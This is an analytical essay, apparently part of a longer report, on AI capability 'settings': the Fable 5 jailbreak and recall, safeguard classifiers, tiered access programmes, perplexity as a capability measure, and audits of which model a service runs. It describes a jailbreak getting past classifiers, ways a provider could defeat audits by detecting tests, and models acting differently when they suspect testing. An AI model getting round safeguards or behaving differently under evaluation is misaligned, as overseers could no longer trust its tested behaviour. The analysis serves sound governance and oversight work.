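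The letter gave no details of the national security concern. As Anthropic understood it, officials believed that someone had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could easily find without any bypass. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if regulators recalled a model for every narrow jailbreak, no company could release new models.

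Anthropic later supported this reply with test results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reported that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration exploit. About 100 cybersecurity leaders had meanwhile signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. According to Stan's summary in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (2026), they argued that the ban disarmed defenders while a Chinese competitor filled the gap.

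Anthropic's reply is persuasive about the harm done. If a weaker model gives the same answer to anyone who asks, blocking that answer in Fable 5 protects very little. Outsiders could also repeat the comparison, since the other models were publicly available. The reply is less persuasive about the setting, because the safeguard failed to block requests it was supposed to block. An official who learned of this on the third day had reason to wonder whether the same technique would work on harder tasks, since Anthropic itself described the model behind the classifiers as the best in the world at cybersecurity. Anthropic concluded after two weeks of study that the technique exposed no ability unique to that model, but nobody in government could have known this on 12 June.

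Anthropic explains the failure by saying that its classifiers start blocking requests well short of real danger. They block requests that are clearly harmful, requests that could serve either attack or defence, and some that are probably innocent. Anthropic calls this last group a "safety margin", and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that only reaches into the margin gives an attacker almost nothing, and Anthropic put the Amazon technique in this category. The vulnerabilities fit that account well, but the exploit fits it less easily, because Anthropic had designed the classifiers specifically to stop exploitation. For the exploit, its argument depends on the example being trivial.

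### The repair and what it cost

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

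On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, so it cleared the version with fewer safeguards before the version with more. Officials could see who the customers were, which evidently reassured them more than the extra classifiers on a product open to anyone.

The 99% figure applies to one technique and doesn't predict how the classifier will do against the next one. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Before launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards.

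Even so, the repair was quick compared with changing a physical limit. The Federation of American Scientists expects that reopening the sealed missile tubes on American submarines would take months. Anthropic retrained one classifier in about two weeks and applied it to all of Fable's users when the service came back. Until then, it could comply with the order only by switching the model off for everyone.

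The dispute was also hard to settle because the industry had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They propose scoring a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a wide release.

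### How the setting has changed since July

Most of the later changes have let Fable's users do more. On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier, and fallbacks on biological topics dropped by about 85% in its tests. Users could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms or a biology course. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic defended the original classifier's breadth, saying that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

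Anthropic released a new version, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that users could now have the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Partly as a result, users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. The safeguards still blocked some vulnerability searches, including scans of compiled programs, whose source code the user doesn't have.

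In June, a technique that made Fable 5 find vulnerabilities contributed to a government order against the model. By September, anyone could get a more capable model to find them just by asking. This supports Anthropic's claim that such requests had been in the safety margin and carried little danger. It also means that the boundary between forbidden and permitted abilities moved in under three months, largely on the company's own judgement.

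Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November and again share one underlying model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's review of the system card, says they differ only in how permissive their safeguards are. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. The fallback model now depends on the subject, with Opus 4.8 answering blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answering blocked biology requests.

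If the two reductions in cybersecurity blocks are comparable, a Fable user in November met roughly a sixth as many blocks as a user in August. The comparison is loose because the September figure comes from one product and the November figure from three. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before and the classifiers have become better at recognising harmless requests. That may well be right, but counting blocks can't confirm it, because a more lenient classifier would also block fewer requests.

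It is harder to say whether the safeguards have held against determined attackers. On 30 June Anthropic reported that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In the system card for the 5.1 versions, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. That is a slightly different claim, because on the proposed scale even a broad jailbreak can score below critical if it is difficult to find or use. Most of the evidence also comes from Anthropic and from testers it invited, and a criminal who had broken the safeguards would have good reason to keep quiet. According to public information, people have got around the setting in small ways, but nobody is known to have used Fable to get the full hacking ability of Mythos.

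### Who gets the higher setting

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that customers now get access to Mythos mainly through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a larger cybersecurity programme with three tiers, which also apply to the newest Opus and Sonnet models.

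| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

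According to Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an individual has to show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must supply their registration details and attest to security measures such as strong login procedures. A firm that wants Red Team Access also needs evidence that it does red teaming professionally, such as a recognised accreditation. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government and sets no target date for a decision.

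Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards. The biology safeguards and the bans on extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage apply in every tier. The life sciences programme loosens the rules for biology and keeps the other safeguards. It has opened more slowly. As of August, Anthropic had enrolled its first participants, while other researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus models.

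In larger organisations, an administrator assigns the higher setting to particular groups of staff, so two colleagues can get different treatment for the same request. If a company using Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its permitted number of users in one of the two higher tiers, all of its workspaces automatically lose the special access until the number comes down. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

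Some customers can use Mythos without being able to prompt it. Since 21 August, Anthropic's code-scanning product, Claude Security, has run on Mythos. It searches a company's software for vulnerabilities and returns a list of findings with suggested repairs. Business customers can use it without joining the verification programme. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk arises when someone can prompt a model directly and steer it towards harm. Claude Security users can't make arbitrary requests, so the restriction doesn't require a classifier to judge their intentions. The drawback is that the product is useful only for the task its makers chose.

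### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. At that stage OpenAI trained its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and used classifiers to watch for suspicious activity. It warned that these measures might also affect legitimate security work. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only scheme.

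In April OpenAI added more tiers, with a version called GPT-5.4-Cyber at the top. Axios contrasted this with Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview that month. Anthropic considered its model too dangerous for wide release, while OpenAI was trying to get its tools to as many defenders as it could verify. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

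OpenAI described three levels for the next model, GPT-5.5. The default version has standard safeguards and suits everyday security work, such as reviewing code and fixing known flaws. Verified defenders get "more precise safeguards" and can use the model to analyse malicious software or confirm that a vulnerability is real. GPT-5.5-Cyber is for authorised attacks, including writing exploits, and comes with stricter checks on the customer and controls on the account.

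These levels closely match Anthropic's. Both companies separate ordinary programming, defensive security work and authorised attacks, and both ask for more proof of identity at each step. Their top levels may differ. Anthropic says explicitly that Fable and Mythos are one set of weights. OpenAI calls GPT-5.5-Cyber "purpose built", which could describe either a separately trained model or the same model behind looser controls. If OpenAI trained it separately, it is not a higher setting of the same model.

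As its models became more capable, OpenAI moved towards the kind of restricted release that Anthropic had chosen in April. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first OpenAI model to reach the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's own safety framework, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. At release the public could use it for defensive tasks such as reviewing code, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI gave full access to the model's cybersecurity abilities to a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and companies in the trusted-access programme. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

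This gives the two companies considerable influence over who is well defended. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to the strongest models now brings an advantage that used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, and that AI companies help decide who gets it. A security team that fails the vetting has to use a weaker model, while an attacker might obtain a strong one elsewhere. Private companies make most of these decisions, whereas a government makes them for the B61. However, the US government helps review the most sensitive applications and showed in June that it could overrule a company.

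## Does a lower setting mean a known, lower level of capability?

Anthropic and OpenAI vet customers for their higher settings because they expect the lower ones to give people less capability, but how much less is hard to say. The lowest setting on a B61-12, by contrast, produces an explosion equal to about 300 tons of TNT. That figure measures the energy released, and it means the same thing to the crew, a planner and a scientist measuring the explosion from another continent. The number of deaths would also depend on the height of the burst, the wind and where people live.

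Some AI settings also specify a single quantity. For example, a developer can cap the number of tokens a model produces in an answer, and the company's software enforces the cap exactly. The cap limits how much computation goes into the answer but doesn't determine how good the answer will be, and no setting on sale today is marked in units of capability.

### Effort settings

The most familiar setting of this kind is effort. Leading models usually write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which lets them split a problem into steps, try an approach and detect mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic let developers choose how much a model reasons, typically from a few named levels such as low, medium and high. At low effort the model reasons briefly or answers at once, so the answer arrives sooner and costs less.

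A customer can infer little about capability from the label "low" without knowing which model it applies to, because a new model at low effort can outperform an old one at high effort. The setting also guides how much the model reasons more than it restricts it, so the model may reason more about a hard question at low effort than about an easy one at high effort.

More computation can greatly improve a model's results on the right kind of problem. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model attempted ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. It solved about 76% of them with limited computation and about 88% with roughly 170 times as much, which halved its failures. That result could not be used to predict the gain in another subject. Extra reasoning does little for a question that depends on a fact the model never learned,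 or for one it already answers correctly almost every time. The same reduction in effort may therefore make the model much worse at one task without affecting another.

Customers also usually pick the effort level themselves. A low level saves them money but doesn't restrain anyone willing to pay for a higher one.

### Repeated attempts

A user at a low setting can also try again. Suppose a model at that setting solves a particular task 2% of the time, the user can check whether each answer works, and the tries are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the odds of the next try. Each try fails with probability 0.98, and all *n* tries fail with probability 0.98^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 - 0.98^n.

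| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 228 | 99% |

If a higher setting solved the same task 51% of the time on the first try, a user could match that rate with 35 tries at the lower setting. If each try at the lower setting cost a tenth as much as one at the higher setting, the 35 tries would cost three and a half times as much as the single try. For this task, the lower setting makes success slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

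Thirty-five tries at a low AI setting can produce the answer that the high setting would have given, but using more bombs doesn't make any one explosion larger. Thirty-five B61s on their lowest setting would release about 10 kilotons in all, in separate explosions of 0.3 kilotons each.

A user who gets many answers from a low setting still has to recognise the correct one. A computer can try hundreds of exploits on a test machine overnight and record which ones work. Someone with a hundred proposed designs for a molecule may need a laboratory and several months to find the good one. A low setting is therefore likely to hold back a chemist more than a hacker, even if the model's success rate per try is the same for both.

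Real tries are seldom independent in the way the formula assumes. A published success rate of 2% is often an average over many tasks. Suppose the model has a 4% chance of solving each task in one half of the set and no chance of solving the rest. With one try at each task, it still solves 2% on average, but with a hundred tries at each it solves only 49%, and no number of tries gets it beyond half. At the extreme, the model always solves 2% of the tasks and never solves the others, so trying again gains nothing. If the user does the same thing each time, differences between tasks always make repeated tries succeed less often than the formula gives for the same average.

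A user who learns from failure can do better than the formula predicts. If the user learns enough from each failed try to raise the next one's chance by one percentage point, from 2% to 3% and so on, the chance of success within ten tries is 49% instead of 18%. But a long run of failures on a company's servers leaves a record, and the company may close the account before the user succeeds. A test that gives a model one try at each task doesn't measure these effects, so a success rate tells us little about a setting unless the tester also reports how many tries the model had.

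### Tools and later methods

A model's capability also depends on the tools a user connects to it. A model that can run code can test its own program and fix the errors, and one that can search the web can look up facts that its weights don't hold. Customers can add such tools to a model at a low setting, and the tools improve from year to year while the setting's name stays the same.

Prompting methods improve too. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on the model that Anthropic released under that name in 2024, warned that outside evaluators with limited access might miss a dangerous ability that users would later find, because users have far more time and can use techniques invented after the test. The commentary contrasted this limited access with that given by Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. A test at a given setting therefore establishes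 a minimum for what a model can do there, but can't rule out that someone will later get more.

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should treat "capability control" as a goal separate from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context, since an answer may suit a classroom and be wrong elsewhere. They define capability control as hard limits that apply in every context, so that nobody can draw out a forbidden ability, even by tricking the model. They concede that practice falls short of this and describe safeguards placed around a finished model as only conditional. An effort setting isn't designed to impose such limits. A classifier is designed to do so for certain subjects, but the jailbreak of Fable 5 in June showed that it can fail.

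### Perplexity as a common measure

In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a common measure of capability so that AI companies could agree on limits to how capable their models may become.

Their candidate was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and its perplexity rises when it gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. A perplexity of 1 would be perfect prediction. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as someone guessing a coin toss. Researchers usually work with the logarithm:

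log-perplexity = -(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. This quantity is also called the loss, and lower is better. Companies measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large amount of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing code, and the training makes whatever worked more likely.

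On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, made the case for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict. OpenAI also published its own log-perplexity figures, which companies usually keep secret. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.7.

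Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits that could loosen as safety methods improve. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

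In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) measured the pace of progress by fitting a trend to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

Perplexity is much less useful for identifying a capability level. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but objected that it doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures behind this objection. Faisal also reports Kaplan's worry that a cap on pretraining alone could push companies towards heavier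 and possibly less safe training afterwards. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet their scores differ by 22 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it is the weaker model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, and scored 130, 133 and 140. Anyone who relies on a low setting for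 safety needs an upper bound on the model's capabilities, but Kaplan concludes that loss usually gives only a lower bound.

Perplexity would also fail to distinguish between settings. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki wrote in a post that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, so a model would have the same figure at low effort and at high. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would also have the same figure, because they share their weights and the classifiers play no part in pretraining. Even if every company adopted perplexity, it would measure the underlying model and not what a particular customer could get from it.

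Comparing results between companies is also hard. OpenAI measured its loss on text from its own codebase, which outsiders can't see. Anthropic uses different data and different units, and Kaplan warns that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) adds that scores shift with the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. He still thinks perplexity is highly useful for tracking one company's models over time, and he urged other companies to publish theirs.

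In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much capability can rise without a change in perplexity. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a line that predicts each model's score on the Epoch index from its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have remained with perplexity held fixed, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave in the same way, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies under a cap would probably put more work into whatever it didn't restrict, which could increase the remaining share.

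Ivanov got similar results when measuring perplexity on code, web pages and miscellaneous text. This weakens one criticism of OpenAI's figures, that measuring on code makes recent models look better than they are because companies now train them more heavily on code. Ivanov also gives an example of how a company might cheat. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to something that does occur, yet it could be excellent at everything else. Real cheating would have to be subtler, but a company could make a strong model look weak without making it any less useful.

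### One score from many tests

Kaplan would add other measures to loss, including a score for the finished model such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI built the index partly because single tests become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing earns 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. A capability level defined by MMLU in 2020 would no longer distinguish between leading models.

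The index joins many tests by item response theory, a method that examiners also use to compare students who sat different papers. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that it places models and tests on one scale, so that a model can receive a score without taking every test. In the usual form of the theory, a model of capability C taking a test of difficulty D has an expected score of

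1 / (1 + e^(-a(C - D)))

where *a* describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and *a* that best fit all the known results together.

This is a better guide to a finished model than perplexity, because it covers what the model does after all its training. In principle, testers could also run it separately at each effort level. But its units are set by convention. Epoch AI estimates that leading models improve by about 0.6 units a year in its underlying framework, while similar progress on the published index is more than ten points a year. Unlike yields in kilotons, the scores can't be compared as ratios, so a score of 150 doesn't mean that a model is twice as capable as one that scores 75.

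The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4. Ivanov cites Epoch's estimate that the best score rises by 16.6 points a year. At that rate, the range spans about five months of progress.

Other scales give somewhat different results. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Hours are easier to understand than index points, so this is the closest thing AI has to a kiloton, though METR's tasks are mostly in software and the 50% threshold is arbitrary. Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, while progress on METR's scale sped up by 40% that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses four such measures, including one for mathematics alone, and doesn't rely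 on any one of them.

A single score describes a setting especially poorly when the setting differs by subject, as Fable's does. Most tests in a merged index have nothing to do with viruses or exploits, so a model with its abilities in those areas blocked could score almost as high as one with no blocks. To describe such a setting, a company would have to report results for each subject, along with the number of tries, the tools and the effort level used.

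### The case against nuclear comparisons

Critics who object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons often point to the same breadth of ability. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that the two technologies are more different than alike. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, which gives inspectors a fairly clear line between peaceful and military use. In AI, they write, "no narrow capability or 'mode' separates peaceful and harmful AI systems". A model that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

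AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes a similar argument and adds that AI has no equivalent of plutonium, a scarce material that a few governments can keep from everyone else. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers move them across borders, and better methods reduce the number a developer needs. Anyone with access to a trained model's weights can copy them.

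Both articles mainly oppose building an international agency for AI on the nuclear pattern. Comparing the settings of one bomb with those of one model requires much less similarity between the two technologies. AI doesn't need an equivalent of plutonium for this comparison, which concerns a machine that already exists and has a known owner. The ease of copying software matters little to the setting while a company keeps the weights on its own servers. It matters a great deal once the weights are public, and Klyman and Piliero point out that further training can cheaply remove a model's safeguards.

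The objection about generality does apply to the narrower comparison, because restricting a model means separating dangerous uses from ordinary ones, and lowering a bomb's yield requires no such separation. Anthropic has shown since June that a company can separate some dangerous requests from ordinary ones, although the abilities behind them remain mixed together in the weights. This looks like the "mode" that Klyman and Piliero thought impossible, but only at the level of requests. Even requests are hard to separate precisely, as the breadth of Anthropic's first biology classifier showed.

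One of the differences between nuclear weapons and AI in AI Frontiers' article favours AI settings. The article argues that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is close to all or nothing, since even a crude one transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it performs better. If so, lowering a bomb's yield may do little to change how an adversary reacts, which fits Russia's warning that it would treat any missile from an American submarine as a nuclear attack. Lowering an AI model's capability by a third, if that could be measured, might remove a good part of the danger. The article acknowledges that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could one day give its owner an all-or-nothing advantage too. A partial reduction would then be worth much less.

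## Can an outsider tell which setting an AI model is running at, and whether it will stay there?

A capability score is useful to an outsider only if the model that was tested is the one now running. An inspector who opens a B61 can read its dial, but a customer of an AI company receives only text and a model name that the company supplies. To know the setting and whether it will last, the customer would have to establish which model is running, which safeguards are on, and whether the company could change either after the check. The table shows roughly what different people can find out in December 2026.

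| | A user | An outside auditor | A government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is answering? | The name the company gives, and whether the answers seem typical | A good estimate, if the auditor has the weights or a trusted service to compare with | The same, plus any records the company hands over |
| Which safeguards are on? | Whether a particular request gets through | How many test requests the safeguards block that day | The same, sometimes before release |
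| Could either change later? | Yes, often without notice | Repeated tests catch many changes but can't prevent them | A law or contract can forbid a change, but someone still has to detect it |

### Comparing answers with a reference model

Most research on model identity concerns models with open weights, because many companies run the same open model and sell access to it. Large models are expensive to run, so a seller can save money by quantising the model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits, or by answering with a smaller model. The customer may never notice, because the text is still fluent.

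*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for checking whether a service is running a particular model. An auditor sends the same prompts, several times each, to the service and to a reference copy of the model on a computer the auditor controls. The repetition is needed because a language model picks its words partly at random, so its answers vary. The auditor then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model.

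The test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token and averages that count over many pairs. With R for the reference model's answers and A for the service's, the difference between them is

D = similarity(R, R) + similarity(A, A) - 2 × similarity(R, A)

Suppose two reference answers to the same prompt match in 12 places on average, and so do two answers from the service. If a mixed pair also matches in 12 places, D is 0 and shows no difference, but if it matches in only 9, D is 6. Because chance alone produces some difference, the auditor can shuffle all the answers into two random piles, compute D again and repeat this many times. If the real D is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the service and the reference differ.

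Gao and colleagues first tried this on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the median detection rate was 77%. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 endpoints (each one company's service for one model) at nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the 31 endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, some by as much as if the company had swapped in another model.

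The test detected a difference but couldn't identify its cause. A company might have quantised the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in its software, and a different mix of answers isn't always worse. Liang also co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this connection and adds that the company didn't see the results before publication.

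### Later tests and their limits

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) later examined how well such a test works against a company that is trying to pass it. The test detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. Classifiers trained to recognise each model's style did no better than chance at telling a quantised model from the original. Asking a model its name didn't help much either, because the company can secretly instruct it to give another. A company could also send only some requests to a cheaper model, which makes the difference harder to detect.

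Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, proposed a test that needs only one answer to each prompt. The prompts can be ordinary, so the audit looks more like normal traffic.

Honest companies also complicate the auditor's work. They choose how much randomness to allow, penalise repetition or add standing instructions, usually without documenting any of it. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, point out that a test which ignores these choices may accuse honest sellers, while one that tolerates them may miss real substitution. Their method examines each answer separately. Every token has a surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it, which is the quantity that log-perplexity averages. For each answer the auditor computes

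z = (total surprisal - expected total) / standard deviation

where the expected total and the standard deviation are those of text that the claimed model wrote itself. A seller's usual choices shift z for all the answers together, so the auditor first corrects for the common shift. A substitute model leaves individual answers that still look odd, and the auditor counts those with z above 3. The endpoint fails if there are more of them than an honest seller would plausibly produce.

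In trials with 200 requests, at a cost of less than 16 cents, the method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 7% of the time. When a substitute model gave a tenth of the answers, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Mei and colleagues also adjusted the two earlier tests to tolerate the same honest variation. In trials with short answers, both adjusted tests missed a 10% substitution every time. Inventors seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own, so this comparison may overstate the new method's advantage. The new method's detection rate never rose above 7% when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and giving long answers.

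A company that lowers a setting for only a few requests would be harder still to catch. Anthropic's abandoned plan to silently weaken some of Fable 5's answers would have affected about 0.03% of traffic. An auditor who sent 200 typical requests would have had about a 6% chance of receiving at least one weakened answer. An auditor who asked about developing rival models would have received many more, but would have needed a reason to test that topic.

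*AgentProv* (2026) argues that, for models working as agents, tests on written text are becoming less reliable and can wrongly suggest that an honest provider has substituted another model. Its own test compares which tools a model chooses in set situations, and it detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested.

### Closed models and their resellers

Several of these tests need the weights of the claimed model, which an outside auditor doesn't have for Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. The auditor can at least check resellers by using the official service as the reference instead.

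Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 where official access is expensive or unavailable. They found 17 of these services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and checked 24 endpoints at three of them. Their main check, called fingerprinting, sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed this check. On services that the team set up itself, where it knew which model was running, the check was right 96% of the time.

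Fingerprinting matched two endpoints sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official service on a hard mathematics exam, and a model that weak should have scored much lower. The fingerprinting may have correctly detected a problem but misidentified the model.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a cheaper way to test resold access and tries it on closed models, including Claude and GPT. All of these methods use the official service as the standard, so they don't help a customer who doubts that service. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that users and outside auditors typically see only a fixed interface, while many checks require access that companies don't give.

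### The right model at the wrong setting

Zhang and colleagues also found what may have been a hidden capability setting. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three resellers, but on a set of medical questions it scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through each reseller. They suggest that the resellers had reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money, though they call this a conjecture. If they are right, customers got the correct weights at a much lower effort setting, which a check of the model's identity could not have detected.

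A user can discover a gap like that by giving both services tasks with known answers. Safeguards are harder to check. The notice that Fable 5's users see after a fallback is good evidence that a classifier reacted, but a missing notice is weaker evidence that none did, because the company's software decides when to show it. An auditor can send many forbidden requests and count how many get through, as government testers in Washington and London have done. The count covers only the requests the testers thought of, and it applies to other users only if the software treats them the same way as testers.

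That assumption was false for Volkswagen's diesel cars. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation accusing the company of installing software that detected official emissions tests. Regulators normally tested cars indoors on rollers, using a fixed pattern of speeds. The software tracked steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and the car ran its emissions controls in full only when these matched a test. On the road, the agency found nitrogen oxide emissions 10 to 40 times above the compliant level. Nearly half a million cars in the United States had the software.

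The inspectors had measured the low emissions correctly, but the car produced them only under test conditions. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars. It admitted what it had done only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models without an explanation.

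An AI company could do something similar. Its software could recognise well-known test questions and send them to the real model, while other customers get the cheaper one. Cai and colleagues list this among the ways to defeat an audit. There is no public evidence that a leading company has done so with its safeguards. As with the cars, the best protection is to test under conditions that look like ordinary use, from accounts the company can't identify. That is difficult at the higher settings, because Anthropic and OpenAI verify customers' identities there.

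The model may also behave differently in tests without any instruction from the company, because current models often suspect they are being tested (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

### How attestation works

Attestation gives the customer evidence from the machine itself, in the form of a cryptographic statement from its hardware about what software it is running.

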